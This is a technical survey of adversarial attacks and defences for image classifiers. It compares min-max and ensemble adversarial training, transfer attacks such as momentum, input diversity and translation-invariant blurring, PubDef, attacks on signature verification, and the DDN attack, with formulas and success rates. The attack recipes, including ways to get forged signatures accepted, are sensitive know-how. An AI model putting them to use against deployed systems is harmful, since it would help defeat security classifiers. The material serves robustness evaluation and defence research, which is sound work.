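Accuracy falls more under PGD than under FGSM, more with many steps than with few, and more under white-box attacks than under transferred ones. This is the order one would expect from a network without serious gradient masking.

FGSM training had brought no robustness to PGD, but networks trained on PGD examples did well against FGSM. Every FGSM example lies within the perturbation set, so a network that correctly classifies the worst perturbation in the set must also correctly classify the FGSM example. PGD only approximates the worst perturbation, but apparently well enough for this to hold. The same reasoning applies to transferred examples and to attacks using the C&W loss, provided they stay within the same set.

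The transfer results depend heavily on how the attacker trains the substitute. On CIFAR-10, PGD examples from an ordinary copy barely affected the min-max-trained network, while those from a second min-max-trained copy lowered its accuracy to 64.2%. An ordinary wide network did better than the defended one on examples of that kind, classifying 79.7% correctly. Examples seem to transfer best between networks that have learned similar features, and min-max-trained networks evidently share weaknesses that ordinary ones lack. The 64.2% figure is more relevant for an attacker who knows about the defence.

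The results were much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the strongest attack lowered the network's accuracy by fewer than ten percentage points, and Mądry and colleagues took this as a sign that secure neural networks were within reach. On CIFAR-10, the network lost almost half of its accuracy to perturbations that people can hardly see. The team called this result "still far from satisfactory", although it was a large improvement on an ordinary network's 3.5% accuracy under attack.

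For 45.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images, 20 steps of PGD found no change of at most 8 levels per pixel that made this network err. Some of those images may have an adversarial example that PGD missed, and later attacks on the same network did lower the figure. The method does not guarantee robustness to changes outside the set used in training. On MNIST, part of the robustness comes from filters that act as brightness thresholds, which remove changes to dark pixels only if those changes are small. Accuracy on MNIST fell sharply soon after the per-pixel limit passed 0.3.

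## Stronger transfer attacks on ensemble-trained models, 2017 to 2026

Ensemble adversarial training aims to resist transfer attacks, so they are the fair test of it. The three ImageNet networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained this way, two Inception v3s and an Inception ResNet v2, became standard targets for research on transfer. Over the next few years, attackers learned to fool these networks far more often, mostly by making attacks depend less on the source network, which the attacker uses to compute the change to the image.

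### Momentum

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* attributes the poor transfer of iterated attacks to overfitting. Networks trained for the same task have similar boundaries between classes, but each also has its own small regions of error near a given image. An attack that follows only the current gradient can easily get stuck in one of these regions and produce an image that fools the source network but few others.

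The momentum attack combines all its past gradients:

gᵗ⁺¹ = μ · gᵗ + ∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)‖₁

xᵗ⁺¹ = xᵗ + α · sign(gᵗ⁺¹)

The running total g starts at zero, and dividing by the L1 norm gives every gradient the same weight. With μ = 1, which worked best, g is the sum of the normalised gradients so far. Suppose the entries for one pixel over three steps are 3, 3 and −1 in some small unit. Iterated FGSM would brighten the pixel twice and then darken it, while the momentum attack would brighten it all three times, because the total is still positive after the third step.

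As the number of steps rose from one to ten, iterated FGSM became less successful on other networks, while the momentum attack stayed about as successful. The momentum attack's successive steps also pointed in more similar directions, which fits the overfitting account. The paper also mentions another possible explanation, that steadier steps make the L2 norm of the total change larger, which alone may help the attack transfer.

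### Input diversity and multiple sources

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* borrows a technique from ordinary training, where randomly altered copies of the training images reduce overfitting. Before each gradient computation, with probability ½, the attack resizes the 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 329 pixels and pads it with zeros to 330. Computing the gradient through the resized image favours changes that still work after small shifts in size and position, which are more likely to fool a network with different filters.

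An attacker can also compute the change on several source networks at once. The momentum paper takes a weighted average of the logits of K networks, Z(x) = w₁Z₁(x) + … + w_K Z_K(x), and attacks the loss of this average. Averaging logits worked better than averaging probabilities or losses. With three sources, the momentum attack fooled an ordinary Inception v3 87.9% of the time when it averaged logits, 83.3% when it averaged probabilities and 81.9% when it averaged losses. The paper compares the adversarial example to a model in training and the sources to its training data. By this analogy, an example computed on more sources should fool unseen networks more often.

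### Success rates on the released networks

These two papers use only images that every tested network classifies correctly without an attack, and report the share that the attack turns into errors. Tramèr and colleagues reported error rates over all images, but these can be roughly converted. Their Inception ResNet v2 misclassified 20.2% of unaltered photographs and 27.0% under the worst of their transfer attacks, so that attack turned about 9% of the network's correct answers into errors (6.8 of every 79.8). The same calculation gives 14% and 12% for the two Inception v3 networks.

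In the table, budgets are in brightness levels out of 255 (out of 256 for the 2017 row). In the other rows, results at 16 levels come from the momentum paper and results at 15 levels come from the input-diversity paper. "Six networks" means four ordinary networks plus the two released ensemble-trained networks that were not the target.

| Attack | Source | Budget | Inception v3, two outside networks | Inception v3, three outside networks | Inception ResNet v2 |
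|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 20 attacks in 2017 (converted) | Held-out ordinary networks | 16 | 14% | 12% | 9% |
| Iterated FGSM | Ordinary Inception v3 | 16 | 7.5% | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| Momentum | Ordinary Inception v3 | 16 | 15.1% | 15.2% | 7.8% |
| Momentum | Six networks | 16 | 37.6% | 40.3% | 23.3% |
| Momentum | Ordinary Inception v3 | 15 | 8.9% | 8.4% | 4.7% |
| Momentum and input diversity | Ordinary Inception v3 | 15 | 14.3% | 14.0% | 7.0% |
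| Momentum | Six networks | 15 | 22.8% | 26.1% | 15.8% |
| Momentum and input diversity | Six networks | 15 | 44.6% | 44.5% | 39.4% |

The 2017 figures held up well against attackers who used a single ordinary Inception v3 as their source model, since even the improved attacks succeeded about as often as the worst-case attack of 2017. With six source models, the best attack succeeded three to five times as often. The choice of a single source also mattered. The momentum attack with input diversity reached success rates of 35.2%, 29.4% and 19.0% on the three targets when computed on a 152-layer ResNet.

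Comparisons between the two papers are unreliable. The same momentum attack with six sources fooled the first Inception v3 37.6% of the time in one paper and 22.8% in the other. A difference of one brightness level can hardly explain that gap, but the papers also used different test images and slightly different attack settings. Within the second paper, where conditions were equal, adding input diversity roughly doubled the success rate on the Inception v3 networks and more than doubled it on the Inception ResNet v2.

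*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) suggests that attackers did not need the other ensemble-trained networks as sources. Its momentum attack used only four ordinary networks and reached 39.7%, 35.5% and 23.8%.

The input-diversity paper reported an average success rate of 73.0% against defences from the 2017 competition, but this overstates how well the attack transfers, because three of the six targets were also among its source models. Against the three real competition entries, the new attack averaged 51.4%, compared with 35.7% for momentum alone. The gain was largest against the second-placed entry (from 45.7% to 69.8%), whose defence uses random resizing and padding, as the attack does. Against the winning entry, the rate rose only from 14.9% to 20.0%.

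### Translation-invariant gradients

The defended networks may still have resisted transfer attacks better than ordinary ones because they relied on different regions of the image. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) compared maps of these regions and found that the ordinary networks' maps were similar to each other but differed from those of the defended networks. A change fitted closely to an ordinary network's regions may therefore miss the ones that matter to a defended network.

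Their remedy is to look for a change that works on many shifted copies of the image at once. With shifts of up to 10 pixels in each direction there are 21 × 21 = 441 copies, and computing a gradient for each would be slow. But convolutional networks respond in nearly the same way to an object wherever it appears, so the gradient at a shifted copy is roughly the gradient at the original. The attacker can compute one gradient, shift it 441 ways and take a weighted average, which amounts to blurring it with a kernel W:

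x′ = x + ε · sign( W ∗ ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) )

The blur removes fine detail that is specific to the source model. It may also make the perturbation more like those that fool robust networks. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a related attack based on the observation that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, especially in adversarially robust models.

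Blurring combines easily with momentum and input diversity. Dong and colleagues' best attack, computed on ordinary networks, fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average. Three of these defences were the released ensemble-trained networks. Even if the attack fooled the other five every time, it must have averaged at least about 52% on these three, more than any attack in the table.

These results are consistent with Tramèr and colleagues' theorem, which gives no useful bound against much stronger attacks. But the guarantee had little practical value, since the stronger attacks needed only public networks and a few extra lines of code.

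Gu and colleagues describe a later, scale-invariant attack that averages gradients over copies of the image with the pixel values halved, halved again and so on. In *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023) objected to weighting all source models equally, because one source's useful information can get lost in the average. Their attack takes a trial step along each source's gradient and measures the loss this causes on the other sources, as a share of the loss that a step along their own gradients would cause. A source whose share averages 80% gets about 2.7 times the weight of one whose share averages 70%. The attack also drops the parts of the gradient where the sources disagree strongly. On ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, it raised the average success rate by more than 15 points over the best earlier combination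 method tested.

### Adversarially trained targets in a 2026 benchmark

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed over a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under the same conditions. They computed image changes of up to 16/255 on an ordinary 50-layer ResNet, using ten steps and 1,000 images. The table shows four of the attacks. Variance tuning extends momentum with a correction based on the average gradient near the image, and GRA is another gradient-based attack. The winning defence of 2017 used the denoiser.

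| Target | Iterated FGSM | Momentum | Variance tuning | GRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ordinary | 36.5% | 57.9% | 70.8% | 84.6% |
| Inception v3, ordinary | 17.7% | 37.4% | 57.3% | 81.9% |
| Denoiser | 5.9% | 17.9% | 47.5% | 73.6% |
| Adversarially trained network | 39.7% | 40.6% | 41.9% | 49.7% |

The denoiser did best of the four against iterated FGSM, but GRA fooled it almost as often as it fooled the ordinary networks. The adversarially trained network, however, had a high error rate that barely depended on the attack.

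Much of that error probably comes from images that the network would misclassify without an attack. The benchmark counts these as successful attacks, and adversarially trained ImageNet networks make many such mistakes. The one that Sitawarin and colleagues used for comparison misclassified 37.0% of unaltered photographs. If the benchmark's network is similar, iterated FGSM added about 3 percentage points to its error and GRA about 13. Better transfer attacks from an ordinary source model have therefore done little against adversarial training, whose main drawback in this setting is lower accuracy on unaltered images.

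This resistance weakens when the source is also robust. *Defense That Attacks* tested 32 pairs of source and target on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and found that robust networks block attacks from ordinary sources but are "surprisingly fragile" to attacks from other robust networks. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same pattern on CIFAR-10. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that attacks from ordinary sources may fail because those sources are sensitive to too many pixels, so the attacks change parts of the image that the defended target smooths over or ignores.

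The robustness of a defended source network seems to have little effect on how well its attacks transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by white-box robustness, ran nine attacks from sources spread across the ranking, and found that source robustness was not a significant factor. An attacker apparently doesn't need the most robust network as a source, and many robust networks are free to download. *Defense That Attacks* warns that wider use of adversarial training could make transfer attacks easier by making more of these networks available.

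### Training against public models

Some evidence also favours ensemble training. Tramèr and colleagues cite *Generating adversarial examples with adversarial networks*, a 2018 paper by Xiao and colleagues that used a neural network to produce the changes. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ensemble-trained networks withstood these attacks, often better than networks trained on iterated attacks. The result covers one kind of attack on two small datasets, so it is only weak evidence about the ImageNet networks.

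PubDef, a defence by Sitawarin and colleagues, is the stronger case for the idea. It starts from a game in which the attacker picks a public source model and an attack method, and the defender picks a network. In the first version, the defender has four networks, each trained against PGD examples from one of four sources. Each network does well against its own source and worse against the others, so the defender should choose among them at random. A theorem by John von Neumann guarantees that each side has a best mix of choices, and when both sides use theirs, the defender averages 73.0% accuracy.

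In the second version, the defender may train any network. Sitawarin and colleagues trained one on all four sources in equal proportion, and its accuracy against the four attacks was 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0%. This single network did much better than the best random choice among specialists. Von Neumann's theorem doesn't cover this version, and nobody knows an efficient way to find its best solution, so game theory gives a reason to use the method but doesn't prove it optimal.

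The choice of sources also rests on a rule of thumb:

1. Sort the public models by training method: ordinary, robust to L∞ changes, robust to L2 changes, and robust to image corruption.
2. Take one model from each group, choosing the most robust one where that applies.
3. Train the network, then attack it from every public model. If another model in some group gives a much stronger attack than the chosen one, swap it in.

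With the full rule for choosing sources, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.6%, compared with an average of 62.9% for four sources drawn at random and 77.3% for one random source from each group.

The table compares PubDef with the best public network of the same design that was trained with white-box adversarial training. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under the most damaging of the transfer attacks from 24 public models.

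| Dataset | PubDef, unaltered | PubDef, robust | White-box training, unaltered | White-box training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 88.6% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.2% | 50.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet | 78.6% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 36.2% |

The CIFAR-10 comparison is the most trustworthy. On CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) and ImageNet, one of the public source models is apparently the same network as the white-box-trained one in the comparison, since it comes from the same paper and has the same design. Unless Sitawarin and colleagues left it out when they attacked that network, the 32.8% and 36.2% are in effect white-box results, and the comparison overstates PubDef's advantage on those two datasets. PubDef's accuracy on unaltered images is a real advantage on all three datasets.

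The attacks included momentum, input diversity and translation invariance, and the strongest on ImageNet combined all three. PubDef therefore withstood the techniques that had defeated the 2017 networks. Attacking four source models jointly did not help either, and PubDef kept 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. However, Sitawarin and colleagues did not try the newer ways of weighting source models.

PubDef also trains faster than white-box adversarial training because the defender can compute all the adversarial examples in advance. By the PubDef paper's estimate, 50 epochs of PubDef take about as long as 26 epochs of white-box adversarial training.

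### When the attacker can do more

PubDef is weak against query-based attacks on ImageNet as well as CIFAR-10. An ImageNet attack that used 1,000 queries and the network's output scores reduced PubDef's accuracy to 32.3%, compared with 57.6% for the white-box-trained network and 17.9% for an undefended one.

Hiding the scores stops the query attack that Tramèr and colleagues described, but not attacks that need only the label. With 1,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10, one label-only attack fooled PubDef with perturbations whose average L∞ size was 0.047, or about 12 brightness levels. The figure was 0.028 for an undefended network and 0.154 for the white-box-trained one, so by this measure PubDef is much closer to no defence than to adversarial training. Label-only attacks had mixed results on ImageNet.

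Sitawarin and colleagues think their assumptions about the attacker suit tasks such as authentication and malware detection, where a failed attempt may expose the attacker at once. The assumptions fail when a company ships the model to its users, because attackers can then extract the parameters. Sitawarin and colleagues cite research on Google's phishing filter and Tesla's Autopilot as examples.

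## How much larger the perturbation must be: the two defences compared, 2018 and 2019

Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira (2019) compared the two defences by measuring how much more each one forces an attacker to change an image. Their paper, *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification*, tested both on the same task with the same attacks.

### A test on handwritten signatures

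A signature verification system decides whether a scanned signature comes from the person it names. An attacker may want the system to accept a forgery or to reject a genuine signature, for example to disown a document after signing it. The study uses both random forgeries, which are other people's genuine signatures, and skilled forgeries, which are deliberate imitations.

A convolutional network called SigNet first learns to tell about 265 people apart by their signatures, given as greyscale images of 150 × 220 pixels with a blank background. The system then drops SigNet's final layer and uses the 2,048 numbers from the layer below to describe each new signature. For each enrolled user, a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin, learns to separate five of that user's signatures from five by each of the other users. Hafemann and colleagues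 tried linear SVMs and SVMs with curved boundaries. The enrolled users came from four standard datasets and did not include anyone SigNet was trained on. With linear SVMs and no attack, the system rejected genuine signatures and accepted skilled forgeries at equal rates of 7% to 12%, depending on the dataset.

Both defences changed only the training of SigNet, not the SVMs. Ensemble training used two variants of SigNet as its outside networks, one with fewer channels and one with fewer layers. Both defences used L2 perturbations, whereas their 2017 versions used L∞.

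The main attacks were C&W and a one-step L2 attack, which moves the image a fixed distance along the gradient:

x′ = x + ε · ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₂

Hafemann and colleagues set ε to 1,000 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255 and then clipped every pixel to that scale. They also tried two attacks that need no gradients, but these hardly ever got a forgery past SigNet. The attacker had one of three levels of knowledge:

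- **Full knowledge:** the attacker has SigNet and the user's SVM.
- **Own SVM:** the attacker has SigNet but trains a substitute SVM on other signatures, including some by the targeted user.
- **Own network:** the attacker also trains a substitute SigNet, without any defence, on different people.

The reported percentages correspond to 174 signatures of each kind. The code released with the study, *adversarial signatures*, selects only signatures that every model classifies correctly before the attack. The attack results therefore don't measure how much either defence lowers accuracy on unperturbed signatures.

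### The noise that C&W needed

When the attacker had full knowledge, the C&W attack always got genuine signatures rejected and skilled forgeries accepted, whatever the defence. It also got at least 93% of random forgeries accepted. The defences differed in how much noise the attack had to add.

Hafemann and colleagues report this noise as root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared pixel change, on the 0–255 scale. Each image has 150 × 220 = 33,000 pixels, so the L2 norm on that scale is √33,000 ≈ 182 times the RMSE. Dividing by 255 converts the L2 norm to the 0–1 scale used elsewhere in this literature, making it about 0.71 times the reported RMSE. The table gives the average RMSE for linear SVMs, with the 0–1 L2 norm in brackets.

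| Goal of the C&W attack | Undefended | Ensemble training | Min-max training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine signature rejected | 1.31 (0.93) | 1.35 (0.96) | 3.19 (2.27) |
| Random forgery accepted | 5.98 (4.26) | 8.61 (6.13) | 10.81 (7.70) |
| Skilled forgery accepted | 2.99 (2.13) | 4.71 (3.36) | 6.18 (4.40) |

For genuine signatures, ensemble training raised the noise an attack needed by only 3%, while min-max training multiplied it by 2.4. This fits the earlier evidence that ensemble training gives little protection against iterated white-box attacks.

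The results for forgeries are harder to reconcile with that evidence. Ensemble training raised the noise needed by 44% for random forgeries and 58% for skilled ones. Min-max training raised it more, by 81% and 107%, but the gains from ensemble training were still substantial. SVMs with curved boundaries gave similar results.

Even without a defence, getting a forgery accepted is harder than getting a genuine signature rejected. A genuine signature only has to move away from the user's other signatures, and many directions do that. A forgery has to end up close to the user's signatures, so fewer directions are useful. Ensemble training may have made those directions harder to find or required a larger perturbation along them, but Hafemann and colleagues did not test any explanation.

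They also compare the noise in their study with an RMSE of 0.004 on ImageNet, and describe the difference as up to three orders of magnitude. However, the ImageNet figure appears to be on the 0–1 scale. Rony and colleagues cite an average L2 norm of 0.96 for C&W's targeted attacks on ImageNet, which corresponds to an RMSE of about 0.5 on the 0–255 scale. On that scale, a random forgery needed about 13 times as much noise as an ImageNet photograph, and a genuine signature needed less than three times as much.

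### Why the one-step attack misleads

The one-step attack gives a very different picture. The table shows how often it succeeded against linear SVMs.

| Goal and attacker's knowledge | Undefended | Ensemble training | Min-max training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine rejected, full knowledge | 100% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Genuine rejected, own SVM | 95.4% | 85.6% | 83.3% |
| Genuine rejected, own network | 60.3% | 45.4% | 23.0% |
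| Skilled forgery accepted, full knowledge | 40.8% | 29.3% | 48.9% |
| Skilled forgery accepted, own SVM | 29.3% | 14.9% | 38.5% |
| Skilled forgery accepted, own network | 2.3% | 1.1% | 8.0% |

For genuine signatures under full knowledge, the one-step attack succeeds 91.4% of the time against both defences, although C&W needed more than twice as much noise against min-max training as against ensemble training. The one-step attack moves every image by the same distance. This is about three times the distance C&W needed on the ensemble-trained network, so when the one-step attack fails there, it has usually moved the image in a poor direction. On the min-max-trained network, the fixed distance was closer to what C&W needed. Two networks can therefore have the same success rate even if one misdirects the attack and the other resists larger changes.

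The problem is clearer with skilled forgeries. Min-max training raised the one-step attack's success rate from 40.8% to 48.9%, yet it doubled the noise an attacker needs with C&W. The rise in success is probably not just chance, because it appears at all three levels of knowledge and for both kinds of SVM. However, these tests share the same forgeries, and there was no rise on the MCYT dataset under full knowledge.

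More useful gradients on the min-max-trained network could explain both results. On the undefended network, C&W needed an average RMSE of 2.99, but a single step with an RMSE of about 4.2 usually failed, so its direction must have been poor. On the min-max-trained network, C&W needed 6.18 on average, but a single step of about 4.9 succeeded almost half the time, so a step along the gradient was evidently much closer to the best available change than on the undefended network. The single step was somewhat larger on the min-max-trained network because clipping removed less of it.

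The one-step attack got at most 3% of random forgeries accepted on any of the networks, which is too few to show the effect of a defence.

### When the attacker knows less

Min-max training did better in the one transfer test where the difference was large, even though ensemble training is meant to resist transferred attacks. When the attacker had to train a substitute network, the one-step attack made the model reject 45.4% of genuine signatures after ensemble training and 23.0% after min-max training. Ensemble training did better on skilled forgeries, where the attack succeeded with 2 of 174 (1.1%), compared with 14 (8.0%) after min-max training.

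The substitute network was trained normally, so this was an easy test for both defences. Mądry and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10 that an attacker can do much better by training the substitute with the same defence.

C&W transferred badly to a separately trained network. It made the network reject only 6.9% of genuine signatures without a defence, 4.6% with ensemble training and 1.7% with min-max training. Hafemann and colleagues see this as further evidence that iterated attacks transfer less well than one-step attacks. But C&W's changes were also only about a third as large, because it searches for the smallest change that fools the substitute. Their comparison therefore mixes the effects of method and size.

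Neither defence helped much against an attacker who had SigNet but not the user's SVM. The C&W attack caused 78.2% of genuine signatures to be rejected with no defence, 79.9% with ensemble training and 74.7% with min-max training. The average noise was still far higher with min-max training (3.28) than with ensemble training (1.43).

### Removing the background

In a further test, Hafemann and colleagues cleaned the attacked images with a standard thresholding method, which sets faint pixels to zero. The system already used this method to remove the paper background. The attacks did not take this extra cleaning into account.

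After cleaning, 18.4% of C&W's changes to genuine signatures still worked on the undefended network, 2.9% on the ensemble-trained one and 77.0% on the min-max-trained one. Cleaning probably helped the min-max-trained network less because min-max training forces the attacker to make larger changes, which are more likely to survive the threshold.

But the 2.9% is weak evidence for ensemble training. Hafemann and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about the filter can plan for it, for instance by adding only pixels bright enough to pass the threshold.

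### Budgets, margins and averages

Ensemble training used a perturbation budget of 5, and min-max training used 2. The paper does not give the units, but the released networks take pixel values from 0 to 1, so the budgets are almost certainly L2 norms on that scale. They correspond to RMSEs of about 7.0 and 2.8 brightness levels on the 0–255 scale. If the norms were instead measured on the 0–255 scale, a budget of 2 would be an RMSE of about a hundredth of a level, far too small to explain the effect of the training.

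Hafemann and colleagues chose these values because larger ones made SigNet less accurate during training. The study therefore compares the defences at roughly the largest budget each could use without that loss of accuracy, and doesn't show how they would compare at equal budgets. Min-max training did better even though it had the smaller budget. Ensemble training used one-step changes of length 5, but the C&W attack still got genuine signatures rejected with an average change of 0.96.

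On the same scale, the one-step attack's perturbation has a length of 3.9 before clipping and roughly 3.4 after clipping on the min-max-trained network. Both lengths are well beyond that network's training budget of 2, so the attack's 91.4% success rate is weak evidence about the network's robustness within the budget.

C&W's distances are not quite minimum perturbations either. Hafemann and colleagues set κ to 1, which makes the attack continue until the SVM's score is half a unit past the decision threshold. A defence that changes the typical scale of these scores changes how much noise is needed for that last half unit, even if the distance to the threshold stays the same.

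The averages also leave out failed attacks. For random forgeries, C&W failed on 2 of 174 signatures without a defence, 12 with ensemble training and 3 with min-max training. The average of 8.61 for ensemble training therefore excludes more of its hardest cases. The effect is much stronger for transferred attacks on forgeries, where the few successes probably come from signatures that were already close to the decision boundary.

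Finally, the attacks used fractional brightness levels, while image files usually store whole ones. Simply rounding the levels weakens adversarial examples, particularly when the noise is only about one level. A slower search over the pixels can usually restore their effect. An attacker who prints noise onto a real signature can only darken the paper, and in early experiments this required about 50% more noise.

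### A faster search for the smallest change

The signature study relied heavily on C&W for its distances, and C&W is slow because it has to search for the weight c. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found that the best weight ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained networks often needed larger weights than undefended ones. So with few steps, the attack may do badly on a defended network only because it starts from the wrong weight.

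Rony and colleagues, a group that included all three authors of the signature study, designed an attack with no such weight. Their decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN) keeps the direction of the change separate from its length. It starts from the original image with a target length of 1 and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image, scale it to a fixed length, and add it to the current change. The length of this step shrinks gradually from 1 to 0.01.
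2. If the current image already fools the network, reduce the target length by 5%. If it does not, increase the target length by 5%.
3. Rescale the new change to the target length, then clip the pixels to the allowed range and round them to whole brightness levels.

The attack uses the gradient only to choose the direction of the change, and sets the length according to whether the network makes an error. At the end, it returns the smallest change that caused an error.

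Suppose the nearest error in the current direction is at a distance of 0.58. The original image does not fool the network, so the length first rises to 1.05. It then falls by 5% at a time and drops below 0.58 after 12 reductions. After that, it moves back and forth across the boundary. An increase of 5% followed by a decrease of 5% multiplies the length by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so each pair of steps lowers it by 0.25%. The search is therefore finer than its 5% steps, and the direction can improve at the same time.

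The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image is one brightness level in one pixel value, which has an L2 norm of 1/255. The attack uses reductions of 5% because 100 of them can shrink a perturbation from a length of 1 to about 0.006, which rounds to a single level.

On undefended networks, DDN found perturbations about as small as C&W's with far less computation. On MNIST, its average perturbation after 100 steps was 1.46, compared with 1.40 for C&W, which used about 54,000 gradients. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.150 for DDN and 0.154 for C&W. On ImageNet, 100 steps of DDN took under ten minutes for 1,000 photographs and gave an average of 0.38, compared with 0.47 for C&W. DDN failed on 0.4% of the ImageNet photographs after 100 steps but fooled the network on all of them after 300.

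### DeepFool and the released networks

Rony and colleagues then ran C&W, DDN and DeepFool on the networks that Mądry and colleagues had released. DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear around the current image. If the true class leads a wrong class by a score of m, and the gradient of that lead has length g, the boundary between the two classes would be m/g away. A lead of 3 and a gradient length of 2, for example, give a distance of 1.5. DeepFool computes this distance for the wrong classes, steps to the nearest boundary and repeats until the label changes. It then stops without searching for a smaller change.

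The table gives the median L2 norm of the smallest change found. When an attack fails on an image, the image is counted as if the attacker had to turn it uniform grey, so failures raise the median, whereas the signature study left them out. The "best of three" column uses the smallest change that any of the attacks found for each image.

| Network | C&W | DeepFool | DDN, 1,000 steps | Best of three |
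|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.41 | 2.29 | 1.43 | 1.39 |
| MNIST, min-max | 2.11 | 5.29 | 1.90 | 1.83 |
| MNIST, DDN-trained | 2.61 | 4.18 | 2.58 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, min-max | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10, DDN-trained | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

On CIFAR-10, min-max training increased the median perturbation almost fivefold, from 0.12 to 0.58. On MNIST, it increased the median by only 31%, from 1.39 to 1.83. Both released networks were trained against L∞ changes, so these distances do not measure the robustness the networks were trained for.

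Using DeepFool alone would have given an MNIST median of 5.29, almost three times the best estimate. It would also have ranked the min-max-trained network above the DDN-trained one, whereas the other two attacks and the combined result give the opposite order. A weak attack can thus rank a less robust defence higher because it happens to work worse against that defence. With perturbations limited to a norm of 1.5, the min-max-trained network kept 93.1% accuracy against DeepFool but 67.3% against the three attacks combined.

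DeepFool did better on an undefended ImageNet network, where its median perturbation was 0.27, smaller than DDN's 0.32, although DeepFool failed on 1.5% of the images and DDN, unlike DeepFool, had to round its pixel values. An attack's results on undefended networks are therefore a poor guide to how well it will test a defence.

C&W has a milder version of the same problem. Its median perturbation was about 1% above the best of three on the undefended MNIST network, but 15% above it on the min-max-trained network. Measured with C&W alone, the gain from min-max training would have appeared to be 49% instead of 31%. On CIFAR-10, C&W gave the right ratio.

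This matters for the signature study, which did not check its C&W results with a second strong attack. An error of 15% would not remove the 2.4-fold gain that min-max training gives on genuine signatures, but it could account for part of the 44% gain that ensemble training gives on random forgeries, if C&W also does worse on the ensemble-trained network.

### Training on the nearest error

DDN is fast enough to use in training. For each training image, Rony and colleagues ran DDN for 100 steps, capped the perturbation's L2 norm at 2.4 on MNIST or 1 on CIFAR-10, and trained the network on the resulting image.

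Min-max training searches for the highest loss within the perturbation budget, whereas DDN training searches for the nearest error. If the budget is 1 and the nearest error is at a distance of 0.6, DDN training uses an image just past the boundary, at about 0.6, while min-max training would probably use one with a higher loss at a distance close to 1. If the nearest error is at 1.4, DDN training shortens the perturbation to the budget of 1, where the network may still classify the image correctly. Rony and colleagues intended DDN training to push the boundary away from each image. They acknowledge that their method lacks the theoretical backing of min-max training, but note that min-max training also relies on approximations in practice.

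The DDN-trained networks did better on both datasets. The table gives accuracy when all three attacks can change an input by up to the stated L2 norm.

| Dataset and L2 budget | Undefended | Min-max (L∞) | DDN training (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.5 | 40.8% | 67.3% | 87.2% |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 9.2% | 38.6% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 0.1% | 56.1% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0.0% | 24.4% | 39.9% |

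They were also slightly more accurate on unaltered images, with 99.0% compared with 98.5% on MNIST and 89.0% compared with 87.3% on CIFAR-10.

Rony and colleagues present this as outperforming the Madry defence, but their networks were trained against L2 changes and the released Madry networks against L∞ changes. A fair comparison needs a network trained by the min-max method against L2 changes. Scionis and colleagues tested one from Mądry's laboratory on CIFAR-10, and it kept 70.4% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5 under their strongest set of attacks, slightly more than the DDN-trained network's 67.6%. The networks and attacks differ, so a gap of three points means little, but these results give no evidence that training on the nearest error beats training on the worst one.

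DDN also worked well when the attacker could not inspect the target. In the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, Rony and colleagues placed first in untargeted attacks and third in both targeted attacks and robust models. They took this as a sign that adversarially trained networks make good substitutes for transfer attacks.

### Combining minimum-norm attacks in 2026

Researchers have long taken the smallest perturbation found by any of several attacks, but they must still choose which attacks to combine and how long to run each. Scionis and colleagues treated this choice as allocating a fixed budget of queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one query.

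They ran a large pool of attacks on 17 defended networks, using 1,000 images for each network, and recorded for each image the smallest change that any attack found. These distances give a curve of robust accuracy against budget, which they call the attack frontier. They then scored each attack or combination of attacks by how close its curve came to this frontier.

The score uses the area under the curve. If a curve goes down to zero, this area is simply the average minimum perturbation, with images that the network already gets wrong counting as 0. Let R be the accuracy on unaltered images times the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. If A is the area under the attack's curve and F the area under the frontier, the score is

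(R − A) / (R − F)

A score of 100% means that the attack matches the frontier. The percentage error in distance can be larger than the score's shortfall from 100%. For example, with R = 1.8, F = 0.60 and A = 0.63, the attack overestimates the average distance by 5% but scores 97.5%.

Scionis and colleagues' algorithm builds a combination by starting with no attacks and repeatedly making the addition that raises the average score most per query. An addition can be a new attack, more steps for an attack already included, a random restart or a search aimed at a particular wrong class. They saved the combinations reached at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image and tested them on 13 other networks. The average scores were within 0.4 percentage points of those on the first 17, so the combinations worked about as well on new defences.

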